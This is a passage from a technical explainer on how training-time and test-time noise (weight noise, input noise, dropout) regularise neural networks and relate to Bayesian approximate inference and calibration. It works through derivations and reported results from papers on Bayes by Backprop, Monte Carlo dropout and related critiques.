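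An approximation can even score better than the exact posterior. If the coin really lands heads 95% of the time, a method that wrongly puts all its probability on 0.95 has an expected NLL of 0.20, compared with 0.29 for the exact posterior. This is luck in the coin example, but it can happen systematically in a neural network, because the prior and the assumed noise in the data are usually wrong to some degree, and an error in the approximation may compensate. For example, extra test-time noise can widen predictions that the exact posterior would make too narrow.

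Scoring several outcomes together can reveal differences that don't show up in single predictions. The exact posterior for the coin gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.67, because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads. The crude version gives 0.64. For small networks, researchers can also compare an approximation with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, provided that the sampler has explored the whole posterior. Sheinkman and Wade suspected that theirs had not.

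## What noise does to the training objective

Engineers usually add noise to raise accuracy, which can work because noise changes the function that training minimises. On average, small noise adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The noisy objective can also be interpreted in Bayesian terms, with the noise representing uncertainty about the weights. The penalty comes from noise during training, whether or not the noise stays on at prediction time.

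### The penalty from weight noise

Let L(w) be the training loss at weights w. At each step, training draws a vector ε of independent standard Gaussian numbers, computes the gradient at w + σε instead of at w, and uses it to update w. For small σ, a Taylor expansion gives

L(w + σε) ≈ L(w) + σ ε·∇L(w) + (σ²/2) εᵀ∇²L(w)ε

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss and ∇²L is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes curvature. The components of ε average zero, so the slope term disappears on average. Products of two different components also average zero, while each squared component averages one. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

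E[L(w + σε)] ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) tr(∇²L(w))

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries and measures total curvature. Suppose the loss has a sharp valley with a minimum of 0.10 and a trace of 100, and a flat valley with a minimum of 0.12 and a trace of 2. Without noise, the sharp valley has the lower loss. With σ = 0.05, the penalties are 0.125 for the sharp valley and 0.0025 for the flat one. The totals are then 0.225 and 0.1225, so the flat valley is better. If the noise differs between weights, with covariance matrix Σ, the penalty becomes ½ tr(∇²L Σ). *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) points out that noise in flat directions contributes little to this penalty, while noise in sharply curved directions can increase it.

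The usual argument for flat regions is that the loss on new data has a slightly different shape from the training loss. If its minimum is a small distance from the trained weights, using those weights raises the loss on new data only a little in a flat valley but a lot in a sharp one. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, call this link between flatness and accuracy contentious. One difficulty is that flatness alone cannot determine accuracy, because multiplying the weights into a rectified linear unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes the curvature but leaves every prediction unchanged.

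*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) traces the use of plain weight noise as a regulariser back to 1996, but its practical results are mixed. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) compared it with ordinary training, using standard deviations of 0.008 to 0.012, and found no clear benefit. Changing the shape of the noise distribution made no difference. A likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the slope term cancels only over many steps, and in any one step it can be much larger than the curvature term. Averaging the gradients at w + σε and w − σε cancels the slope term immediately. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) cites a 2024 result that noise in opposite directions regularises the trace better.

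Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) showed in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* that adding noise to all layers at once makes the variance of the output explode as layers become very wide. Adding noise to only one layer at each step avoids this, and in their experiments it performed better on new data than ordinary gradient descent.

### Linear models

In a linear model with squared loss, the effect of noise can be calculated exactly. The prediction is f = Σ wᵢxᵢ and the loss is ½(y − f)². If the noise leaves the average prediction unchanged, the expected loss is the ordinary loss plus half the variance of the prediction. Dropout at rate p sets each input to zero with probability p and otherwise divides it by 1 − p, which keeps its average at xᵢ and gives it a variance of xᵢ² p/(1 − p). The added terms are:

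| Noise during training | Term added to the expected loss |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the inputs | ½ σ² Σ wᵢ² |
| Dropout on the inputs | ½ p/(1 − p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ² |
| Gaussian noise on the weights | ½ σ² Σ xᵢ² |

Input noise adds a ridge penalty, a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks the weights towards zero. Dropout adds a similar penalty but scales each squared weight according to the size of its input. The term for weight noise does not contain w, so it leaves the best weights unchanged. For w = (3, 1) and x = (1, 2), dropout at rate 0.5 adds 6.5, and halving the weights would reduce this to about 1.6. Weight noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.025 whatever the weights are. The Taylor expansion gives the same results because the squared loss of a linear model has the same curvature everywhere.

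With squared loss, weight noise therefore has an effect only if the prediction is nonlinear in the weights. This does not require nonlinear activation functions, as two stacked linear layers are enough. If f = w₁w₂x and both weights carry noise, the expected loss gains

½ σ²x²(w₁² + w₂²) + ½ σ⁴x²

For a given product a = w₁w₂, the sum w₁² + w₂² reaches its minimum of 2|a| when the two weights have equal size. At that minimum, the noise acts as a penalty of σ²x²|a| on the overall slope a. Orvieto and colleagues derive the matrix version, a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which favours maps that use few independent directions.

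A nonlinear loss also changes the effect of noise. Suppose a linear model answers yes-or-no questions and passes its score f through the logistic function to get r, the probability of yes. Weight noise adds about ½ σ² r(1 − r) Σ xᵢ² to the NLL. The factor r(1 − r) falls from 0.25 at r = 0.5 to 0.0099 at r = 0.99. Training cannot change the inputs, so it can reduce this penalty only by making predictions more confident.

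Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, found the same factor for dropout. Over training examples n, the approximate penalty is

½ p/(1 − p) Σₙ rₙ(1 − rₙ) Σᵢ wᵢ²xₙᵢ²

The penalty falls when weights shrink, which usually lowers confidence, but it also falls when predictions become more confident. It does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for a confident mistake as for an equally confident correct answer, and only the ordinary loss distinguishes them.

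The approximation understates the penalty for very confident predictions. With one feature and a dropout rate of 0.5, the exact penalty never falls as the weight grows, but it levels off at ½ log 2, or about 0.35. A ridge penalty keeps growing, so it discourages extreme confidence much more strongly.

The dropout penalty does not penalise a weight on examples where its feature is zero, so a rare but informative feature can keep a large weight. Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 irrelevant ones. They trained on 75 examples in each of 100 runs. On test examples with an informative feature active, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with a ridge penalty. Over all test examples, it was 55% and 53%. They turned the noise off at prediction time and compared only accuracy.

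### Input noise and smooth functions

For a network with nonlinear layers, input noise penalises the slope of the function that the network computes. With squared loss, Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the inputs adds

(σ²/2) Σᵢ [(∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f − y) ∂²f/∂xᵢ²]

The second part can be negative, so the whole expression is a poor penalty to minimise directly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the second part disappears at the minimum, up to terms of higher order in the noise, because the network's output there is close to the average target for each input and f − y averages zero. This leaves the squared slope, a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises rapid changes in the function. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, so the result is the ridge penalty in the table.

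Bishop's argument assumes small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to match the average targets. Orvieto and colleagues drop a similar term for weight noise, arguing that a sufficiently large network can fit the training data exactly. For yes-or-no classification, Bishop's penalty is the squared slope of r divided by r(1 − r). This equals r(1 − r) times the squared slope of the score, so the penalty again includes a factor that is small for confident predictions.

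Camuto and colleagues extended the analysis to noise in the activations. They added Gaussian noise at every layer except the output and found a main penalty of

½ Σₖ σₖ² tr(JₖᵀHJₖ)

where σₖ² is the variance of the noise at layer k, Jₖ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the activations of that layer, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared loss, H is the identity matrix and the penalty is simply the sum of squared slopes.

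A function that oscillates quickly has steep slopes. The average squared slope of sin(ωx) is ω²/2, so a wave with ten times the frequency receives 100 times the penalty. Layers near the output receive the strongest regularisation, because noise from every earlier layer passes through them. In 2020, Camuto and colleagues trained six-layer networks to fit sums of sine waves. The networks trained with noise learned weaker high frequencies and overfitted less than those trained without it. Weakening high frequencies raises accuracy when they reflect chance features of the training data, but strong noise can also remove real detail.

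The effect on calibration is harder to predict. Camuto and colleagues reported better calibration in networks trained with noise, and attributed it to smoother functions with lower measures of complexity. But in classification the matrix H contains the factors r(1 − r), which shrink as predictions become more confident. Smoothness and this factor can have opposite effects on confidence. Ferianc and colleagues later observed that generalisation often conflicts with calibration, which suggests that the effect of smoothness does not always dominate.

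### Explicit and implicit effects of dropout

The expected loss explains only part of dropout's effect. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, define the explicit effect as the difference between the expected loss with dropout and the loss without it. Training estimates the expected loss by drawing one random set of units to drop for each example. This makes the gradient noisy, and the noise can have a separate, implicit effect.

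To separate dropout's explicit effect, which comes from changing the expected objective, from the effect of its gradient noise, Wei and colleagues averaged the loss over k random sets of dropped units before each update. This leaves the expected objective unchanged but divides the variance of the gradient noise from dropout by k. Language models trained on the small Penn Treebank text collection performed worse as k increased, which would not happen if only the explicit effect mattered. Adding the missing gradient noise back restored the performance of ordinary dropout.

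They also replaced dropout with a formula for each effect. Their explicit penalty has nearly the same form as the one for Gaussian activation noise, but with the noise scaled by the size of each activation. The results on Penn Treebank were as follows, in perplexity, which is the exponential of the NLL per word, so lower is better:

| Training method | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ridge penalty | 112.04 |
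| Explicit penalty only | 84.52 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 |
| Explicit penalty and matching gradient noise | 72.99 |

The explicit penalty accounted for most of the improvement, and gradient noise for the rest. When Wei and colleagues weighted all output words equally in the penalty, instead of by the curvature of the loss, perplexity rose to 108.76. So much of the benefit came from stabilising predictions for words to which the model gave intermediate probabilities.

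The implicit effect depended on the amount of data. On WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words and symbols, ordinary dropout reached a perplexity of 23.39 and averaging over four random sets reached 23.14, so reducing the gradient noise did no harm. With one fifth of the data, the same averaging raised perplexity from 46.05 to 47.40. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that dropout leads to flatter minima than plain gradient descent, which they also attribute to an implicit effect.

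### The same objective as Bayesian inference

Variational inference chooses a distribution q(w) from a convenient family to approximate the posterior. It measures the mismatch between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)], which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Combining this definition with Bayes' rule gives

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q(w)‖p(w)) + KL(q(w)‖p(w|D))

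The last term is never negative, so the first two terms on the right, the expected log-likelihood minus the divergence from the prior, are a lower bound on log p(D). Because the left side does not depend on q, any change to q that raises this variational bound lowers q's divergence from the posterior by the same amount.

Now let q be a Gaussian with mean m and the same variance σ² for each of d weights, and let the prior be a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s². The divergence from the prior is

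KL(q(w)‖p(w)) = ‖m‖²/(2s²) + (d/2)[σ²/s² − 1 − log(σ²/s²)]

If σ is fixed, the second part is a constant and training can ignore it. Maximising the bound then means minimising

E[L(m + σε)] + λ‖m‖², with λ = 1/(2Ns²)

where L is the average NLL over N training examples. This is ordinary training with weight noise and weight decay, the standard name for a ridge penalty on a network's weights. With 50,000 examples and a prior variance of 1, the matching weight decay is 0.00001. An engineer who trains this way is already fitting a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, and can use it by keeping the noise on at prediction time.

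This equivalence holds for every fixed σ, so it gives no reason to choose one value over another. To let the bound choose, we have to keep the terms that contain σ. Applying the Taylor expansion and giving each weight its own variance, the best value is approximately

σᵢ² = 1/(N hᵢ + 1/s²)

where hᵢ is the curvature of the average loss in the direction of weight i. The noise should shrink as the dataset grows, and it should be smaller for weights that the data determine precisely.

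### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, introduced Bayes by Backprop, which learns the variances together with the means. Each weight has a mean μ and a second parameter ρ, and its standard deviation is σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), which is always positive. Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number ε for every weight.
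2. Set w = μ + σε.
3. Compute the cost log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D|w), a one-sample estimate of the negative of the bound.
4. Find the gradient of this cost with respect to w by ordinary backpropagation.
5. For the gradient in μ, add the direct effect of μ on log q(w).
6. For the gradient in ρ, multiply the gradient in w by ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) and add the direct effect of ρ on log q(w).
7. Move μ and ρ a small distance against their gradients.

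The method depends on step 2, which writes w as a fixed function of μ, ρ and separate random numbers so that gradients can pass through the random draw. The likelihood pushes σ down wherever noise harms the fit, while the divergence from the prior pushes σ up towards the prior's width. The method doubles the number of parameters, and in Blundell and colleagues' experiments each training step took about twice as long as with dropout.

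The results of Bayes by Backprop depended heavily on the prior. In 2015, Blundell and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 1,200 units to recognise handwritten digits. Test error was 1.88% with ordinary training, 1.36% with dropout and 2.04% with Bayes by Backprop and a Gaussian prior. A prior that mixed a wide and a very narrow Gaussian reduced the error to 1.32%, only four fewer mistakes than dropout in 10,000 test images. With the single Gaussian prior, error rose as the layers became wider. Sheinkman and Wade later saw a similar pattern, with mean-field inference failing in some of their widest networks.

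The narrow part of Blundell and colleagues' prior had a standard deviation of at most about 0.0025. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* gives defaults of 0.1 and 1.5 for the two parts, so two networks trained with "Bayes by Backprop" may have very different priors.

Blundell and colleagues also removed the 95% of weights with the smallest means relative to their standard deviations, and error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%. Most of the weights with relatively large learned noise therefore contributed little to the predictions. The digit experiments measured error rates but not calibration, so they do not show whether the learned standard deviations gave trustworthy probabilities.

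### Dropout as an approximate posterior

Gal and Ghahramani derive Monte Carlo dropout from a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a deep Gaussian process feeds the output of each process into the next. They first replace an integral in the process with an average over K random terms, which gives a neural network with K hidden units and a Gaussian prior on its weights.

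The next step is to choose an approximation q in which each unit's outgoing weights come from one of two very narrow Gaussians of equal width. With probability 1 − p, the Gaussian is centred on a learned vector, and with probability p, it is centred on zero. Drawing once from q for each training example then has almost the same effect as dropout, because a unit whose outgoing weights are all close to zero has almost no influence.

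The divergence of this mixture from the prior has no simple formula. Gal and Ghahramani approximate it for a large number of hidden units and a small width, and for each layer they obtain a multiple of the squared learned weights, plus terms that depend only on the width. The objective becomes the usual dropout loss with weight decay, where the weight decay λ satisfies

τ = (1 − p) l²/(2Nλ)

Here τ is the precision of the observations, which is one divided by the variance of the noise in the data, and l is a length-scale that expresses how quickly the function should vary. The predictive variance is the variance of the random passes plus 1/τ.

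The argument depends on several conditions:

- The layers have many hidden units.
- The prior on the weights is Gaussian.
- The two narrow Gaussians have a tiny width that stays fixed during training.
- The precision τ and the dropout rate p also stay fixed.

The fixed width matters because the divergence from the prior becomes infinite as the width goes to zero. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by setting the width to a tiny fixed value, such as 10⁻³³, which makes the term that would become infinite a constant. Their derivation interprets a chosen dropout rate in Bayesian terms but does not select the rate. Later methods learn it from data.

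The formula for τ also makes the stated uncertainty depend on weight decay, which engineers often tune for accuracy. With 10,000 examples, a dropout rate of 0.1, a length-scale of 1 and a weight decay of 0.00001, τ is 4.5 and the implied variance of the data noise is 0.22. Doubling the weight decay doubles this variance to 0.44 unless the engineer also changes the length-scale, even though the actual noise in the data is the same.

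### Monte Carlo Noise Injection

In 2025, Yuan and colleagues adapted this derivation to Gaussian weight noise and called the method Monte Carlo Noise Injection. The network uses weights w + αε, where ε is the Gaussian noise, during both training and prediction. The noise level α can be fixed or learned along with the weights.

Learning α weakens the link with the variational bound. The derivation omits the terms that depend only on the width of the noise, which is correct when the width is fixed. When training can change α, those terms matter, because they include the −log σ term that prevents the noise in Bayes by Backprop from vanishing. Yuan and colleagues instead offer an optional term, −λ‖α‖², which lowers the loss as the noise grows. Because λ is another setting to choose, the learned noise need not maximise the bound.

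On the simulated curve, weight noise with α = 0.05 gave narrower intervals than dropout at rate 0.2 and also covered more of the observations. Learned noise performed similarly to fixed noise. But the method's predictive variance comes only from the random passes, with no equivalent of Gal and Ghahramani's 1/τ, so the weight noise has to account for the scatter of the observations as well as uncertainty about the curve.

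Yuan and colleagues also tested the method on eight standard regression datasets, choosing settings by cross-validation loss. Either the fixed or the learned version had the lowest error on every dataset, although many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The NLL was better than that of Monte Carlo dropout on six of the eight, in one case by 952, which implies that typical errors under dropout were more than 40 times the stated standard deviation. A gap that large is more evidence that the baseline was very poor than that the weight noise was well calibrated. The baseline's variance probably left out the noise in the data.

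The results on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, show test-time noise improving calibration at some cost in accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 72.05% | 0.0198 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 70.79% | 0.0187 |
| Fixed weight noise | 71.08% | 0.0192 |
| Learned weight noise | 71.19% | 0.0143 |

Over five runs, the standard deviation of the ECE was between 0.003 and 0.005. Only learned noise lowered the average ECE by more than this, and only slightly more.

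### Noise tuned for accuracy and the width of the posterior

The noise level that gives the best held-out accuracy need not match the width of the posterior, because that noise level depends on how much smoothing the network needs, while the posterior's width depends on how precisely the data determine each weight.

A linear model with one weight illustrates the gap. Suppose there are 100 training examples, every input is 1, and both the prior and the noise in the data have a variance of 1. The posterior variance of the weight is then 1/101, a standard deviation of about 0.1. Training with Gaussian weight noise gives the same average weight for every σ, so test error with the noise off doesn't depend on σ and can't be used to choose it. But if the noise stays on at prediction time, the standard deviation of the predictions across passes is σ, so setting σ to 0.01 or 1 makes the stated uncertainty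 about the weight ten times too small or ten times too large.

In a deep network, σ does affect accuracy, so tuning gives a definite value, but that value reflects the best amount of smoothing rather than the width of the posterior. With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the posterior in the linear model would be about ten times narrower, but there is no reason to expect the best amount of smoothing for a deep network to change by the same factor. Dropout at a fixed rate has a related problem, since its relative spread does not shrink as data accumulate.

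The variational bound also leaves out the implicit effect that Wei and colleagues measured. The bound contains only the expected loss, which stays the same when training averages over more random draws. On Penn Treebank, such averaging made the results clearly worse, so part of the benefit of dropout came from gradient noise. A dropout rate chosen on held-out data can therefore perform well partly because of this noise, yet Monte Carlo dropout uses the same rate to set the spread of its predictions.

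## How noise changes confidence and where the uncertainty goes wrong

When noise stays on at prediction time, averaging the network's forward passes changes its confidence, and the disagreement between passes serves as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Averaging may lower confidence too much or too little. The uncertainty estimate may also be wrong, because the passes can disagree on inputs where the training data determine the answer well and agree on inputs the data do not cover.

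### Averaging over a noisy score

A yes-or-no classifier computes a single score, called a logit, and turns it into the probability of yes with the logistic function, sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). Suppose that noise in the weights makes the logit vary from pass to pass as a Gaussian with mean a and standard deviation s. The probability averaged over many passes is then approximately

sigmoid(a/√(1 + πs²/8))

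Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show where the formula comes from. The logistic function has nearly the same shape as Φ(√(π/8) × a), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Averaging this function over the noise gives exactly Φ(a/√(8/π + s²)), and using the same approximation to convert Φ back to the logistic function gives the formula.

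With a = 3 and no noise, the probability of yes is 95.3%. With s = 2, the formula divides the logit by 1.60 and the probability falls to 86.7%, close to the 87.0% from numerical integration. Confidence falls because the logistic curve flattens near its top. Raising the logit from 3 to 5 adds only 4 percentage points to the probability, while lowering it from 3 to 1 subtracts 22.

The predicted class stays the same, because dividing a logit by a positive number cannot change its sign. Whether the noise helps depends on how accurate the network is at that level of confidence. If the network is right 87% of the time when it is 95.3% confident, the noise corrects its overconfidence. If it is right 95% of the time, the same noise makes a well-calibrated network underconfident by about 8 points.

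If s is the same for every input, the noise has the same effect on the probabilities as a softmax temperature of √(1 + πs²/8), which takes much less computation to apply. Test-time noise is worth the extra computation only if s varies between inputs so that confidence falls most where the network's predictions are least reliable.

With three or more classes, averaging can also change the prediction. Suppose the scores for cat and fox are fixed at 1 and 0.9, while the score for dog has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 5. Dog has the lowest average score, but its score is the highest by a wide margin in nearly half of the passes, so its averaged probability is about 44%, compared with 30% for cat. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) uses a multi-class version of the formula, which shrinks each score according to its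 own variance. This version would rank dog last here, so it can be unreliable when the classes have very different amounts of noise.

Kristiadi and colleagues focused mainly on inputs far from the training data. If we multiply an input to a network of rectified linear units by a growing factor δ, the logit eventually grows in proportion to δ, and confidence approaches 100% however little the input resembles the training data. With Gaussian noise in the weights, the logit's standard deviation s also grows in proportion to δ, so the limit can be below 100%. For example, if the logit is 3δ and s is 2δ, confidence approaches 91.6% as δ increases.

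Kristiadi and colleagues proved in 2020 that such a limit exists for yes-or-no classifiers, even when only the last layer has random weights. In their experiments they added the noise after ordinary training, using the Laplace approximation. Wider noise lowers the limit, but they warn that it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs and can leave the network underconfident there.

### Soft labels combined with ensembles

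Label smoothing and MixUp act only during training, and they lower confidence by changing the targets. A network that perfectly fits a smoothed target of 0.91 is about 91% confident, even if it classifies 97% of new images correctly.

MixUp blends pairs of examples in random proportions. If the first example's share is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the larger share averages 0.75. A blend of two classes therefore rarely has a target close to 1.

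Single networks are often overconfident, so lowering their confidence tends to improve calibration. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that the correction can go too far when the predictions are also averaged. They trained wide 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested three kinds of averaging: deep ensembles of four networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, and BatchEnsemble, in which four networks share most of their weights. In every case MixUp raised accuracy on the ordinary test images and made calibration worse. The results for deep ensembles were:

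| Test images | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Without MixUp | 96.66% | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10 | With MixUp | 97.11% | 0.0615 |
| CIFAR-100 | Without MixUp | 82.7% | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 | With MixUp | 83.90% | 0.0942 |

The ensembles trained with MixUp were more underconfident than single networks trained with MixUp. Wen and colleagues call this compounding underconfidence. It happens partly because averaging the members' predictions usually raises accuracy but can never raise confidence above the members' average. An ensemble's confidence is the average probability that its members give to the class it predicts, and no member gives that class more than its own highest probability.

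Suppose each network in an ensemble is right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 97%. If averaging their predictions raises accuracy by two points and lowers confidence by one, both become 96% and the overconfidence disappears. If MixUp has instead produced networks that are right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 92%, the same changes increase their underconfidence from three points to six.

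Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Soft labels train a network as if the labels were noisy, though the labels of these photographs mostly are not, and the ensemble then adds uncertainty about the weights. As evidence, they found that label smoothing also worsened the calibration of all three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10, especially at strengths of 0.2 and above. AugMix, which distorts images without changing their labels, improved the deep ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.0078 to 0.0059.

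But on CIFAR-100, AugMix raised the deep ensemble's ECE from 0.021 to 0.0513, so soft labels cannot be the only cause of poor calibration in these ensembles. MixUp harmed calibration much less on ImageNet, where adding it to BatchEnsemble raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and ECE only from 0.020 to 0.021. On CIFAR-10, a bias-corrected calibration error and a kernel measure gave the same ranking as ECE, so the main result there does not depend on ECE's defects.

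The effect also reversed on images with added blur, noise and other corruptions. The ordinary deep ensemble was overconfident on these images, and MixUp lowered its ECE from 0.098 to 0.080 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.138 to 0.089 on CIFAR-100. Choosing between the two ensembles by their ECE on clean images alone would therefore mean picking the one with worse accuracy and calibration on corrupted images.

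### Dropout and the amount of data

A model with a single weight shows how Monte Carlo dropout's predictions can still vary from pass to pass when there is enough data to determine the answer.

Each input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the output is 2x plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The model predicts wx, with dropout at rate 0.1 during both training and prediction. Each pass therefore uses a slope of w/0.9 with probability 0.9 and a slope of 0 with probability 0.1. With plenty of data, the expected loss is

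½(2 − w)² + ½ × (0.1/0.9) × w² + ½

The middle term is the dropout penalty, and the last term comes from the noise in the data. The minimum is at w = 2/(1 + 1/9) = 1.8. Nine passes in ten then have a slope of 2 and the rest have a slope of 0, so the slope has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. None of these values depends on n, the number of training examples.

After n examples, the exact posterior for the slope has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. With 10,000 examples, a slope of 0 is 200 standard deviations from the true slope, but dropout still gives it a probability of 10%.

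An ordinary calibration test might barely detect this error. A new observation has its own variance of 1, and adding the variance of the passes gives a total standard deviation of 1.17, when the correct value after 10,000 examples is 1.00. The error is much larger in how dropout divides the uncertainty between its sources. Dropout attributes 26% of the total variance to lack of data, while the exact posterior attributes 0.01%. Someone who relied on dropout to decide whether to collect more data would keep collecting it needlessly.

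Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer raised this objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* in 2018, and Osband had made a similar one in a workshop paper two years earlier. They also pointed out that duplicating the dataset leaves the dropout predictions unchanged. If the copies were new observations with the same values, the exact posterior would narrow, but the average loss that dropout training minimises would stay the same.

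Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, add that the objection assumes a fixed dropout rate and fixed weight decay, but Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires weight decay to fall as the dataset grows. Reducing the weight decay doesn't help in the one-weight model, because the spread still approaches 0.6 as the weight decay approaches zero.

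### Adapting the dropout rate

The main reply to Osband's objection is that engineers should not keep the dropout rate fixed. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) fit the rate p to the data, like the weights, as part of the approximate posterior, and state that it should fall to zero as the data grow without limit. In the one-weight model, where the spread is 2√(p(1 − p)), p would have to be about 0.0025 after 100 examples and 0.000025 after 10,000 to match the exact posterior.

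When the dropout rate p is fixed, a network can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which harms the fit. When p is learned, the variational bound includes a term that favours rates near 0.5. The influence of this term is proportional to 1/n, so with more data the likelihood has more influence and pushes the rate down.

In 2017, Gal and colleagues tested the objection that dropout's uncertainty cannot respond to the amount of data. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on data from the line y = 2x + 8 with a noise variance of 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the spread of predictions across passes shrank and the estimated data noise approached its true value. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 at 10,000 points. The shrinking spread answers the objection, but it does not show that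 the spread had the right size, because the test did not compare it with an exact posterior.

A learned rate can also make the spread too small. For the one-weight model, minimising the same objective on n examples gives a rate of roughly e^(−2n), which is practically zero when n is 100. The passes would all agree, although the exact posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.1. This is because the model has only two possible slopes, 2 and 0, and once the data rule out 0, optimising the variational bound puts nearly all the probability on 2.

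The 1/√n standard applies only when the model stays the same as the data grow, but engineers often use larger networks for larger datasets. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer and a restricted prior that let them calculate the exact predictive distribution. When they increased the number of examples, inputs and hidden units in proportion, and put the prior on weights that fitted the data well, the predictive distribution did not narrow. A spread that doesn't shrink is therefore clear evidence against an approximation only if the exact posterior would have shrunk.

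### What determines the size of the dropout spread

If the amount of data does not determine the spread, other quantities must. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, extended and corrected Osband's analysis. They considered a linear model that adds up K equal weights, drops each one with probability p and learns to predict a value whose average is ȳ. After training, the variance across passes is

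K p(1 − p) ȳ²/(K − Kp + p)²

With K = 1, p = 0.1 and ȳ = 2, the formula gives a variance of 0.36, which matches the standard deviation of 0.6 in the one-weight model. With 500 weights, the standard deviation falls to 0.03, even though the data are the same. The formula doesn't include the number of examples or the noise in the data.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked this with K = 500 and 3,200 training values around a mean of 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the predicted variance was 0.050. The measured variance was 0.058 when the data had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.076 when it was 10. A hundredfold increase in the variance of the data therefore raised the variance of the passes by only about a third. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 had a much larger effect, giving measured variances of 0.214 and 0.249.

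In the formula, the standard deviation of the passes is proportional to the predicted value and therefore depends on the units. For example, 20 °C is 293 kelvin, so a model of this kind would have a spread about 15 times as large if it predicted the same temperature in kelvin.

The pattern also appeared in a small nonlinear network trained on 32,000 examples. When the last layer had no bias (a constant added to the output), the spread grew with the predicted value, even though the data contained no noise. When the last layer had a bias and the task was to predict a noisy constant, training set all the weights to zero and the bias alone produced the prediction, so the spread disappeared. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because later nonlinear layers can weaken the link between the output and its spread.

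### A finite set of networks

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) traces these problems to the form of the approximate posterior. When dropout acts on each of P weights, every weight is either at its learned value or at zero, so only 2ᴾ networks are possible. A Gaussian approximation has one parameter for the centre of each weight and at least one more for its width, whereas dropout has only the learned value, which determines both. This explains why the spread in Verdoja and Kyrki's model grows with the predicted value.

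In one test, Le Folgoc and colleagues generated data from ten smooth basis functions with random weights and fitted a model of the same form. The exact posterior was a single Gaussian, but dropout produced 1,024 separate models, none of which was the true one. Dropout therefore assigned the true model zero probability, and its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. The divergence was between 0.8 and 4.3 for the Gaussian approximations, including a mean-field one.

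Any finite set of networks, including a deep ensemble, almost always gives the exact true weights zero probability, but its averaged predictions can still be good. The infinite divergence depends on treating each possible network as an exact point, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation gives each one a tiny width.

Le Folgoc and colleagues make a more serious criticism. They point out that dropout can be seen as a different Bayesian model, in which every weight has a random on-off switch. Full Bayesian inference would use the data to learn which switches are likely to be on, but Monte Carlo dropout draws them from their prior, with the same probability before and after training. This is why a slope of 0 in the one-weight model still has a 10% probability after 10,000 examples.

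### Gaps between training data

The spread should also widen in gaps between groups of training points, where the data leave the function undetermined. Foong and colleagues proved that Monte Carlo dropout cannot do this in a regression network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, provided that dropout does not act on the inputs. The variance of the output at an input x is

V[f(x)] = Σᵢ V[wᵢ] × max(0, aᵢ(x))² + V[b]

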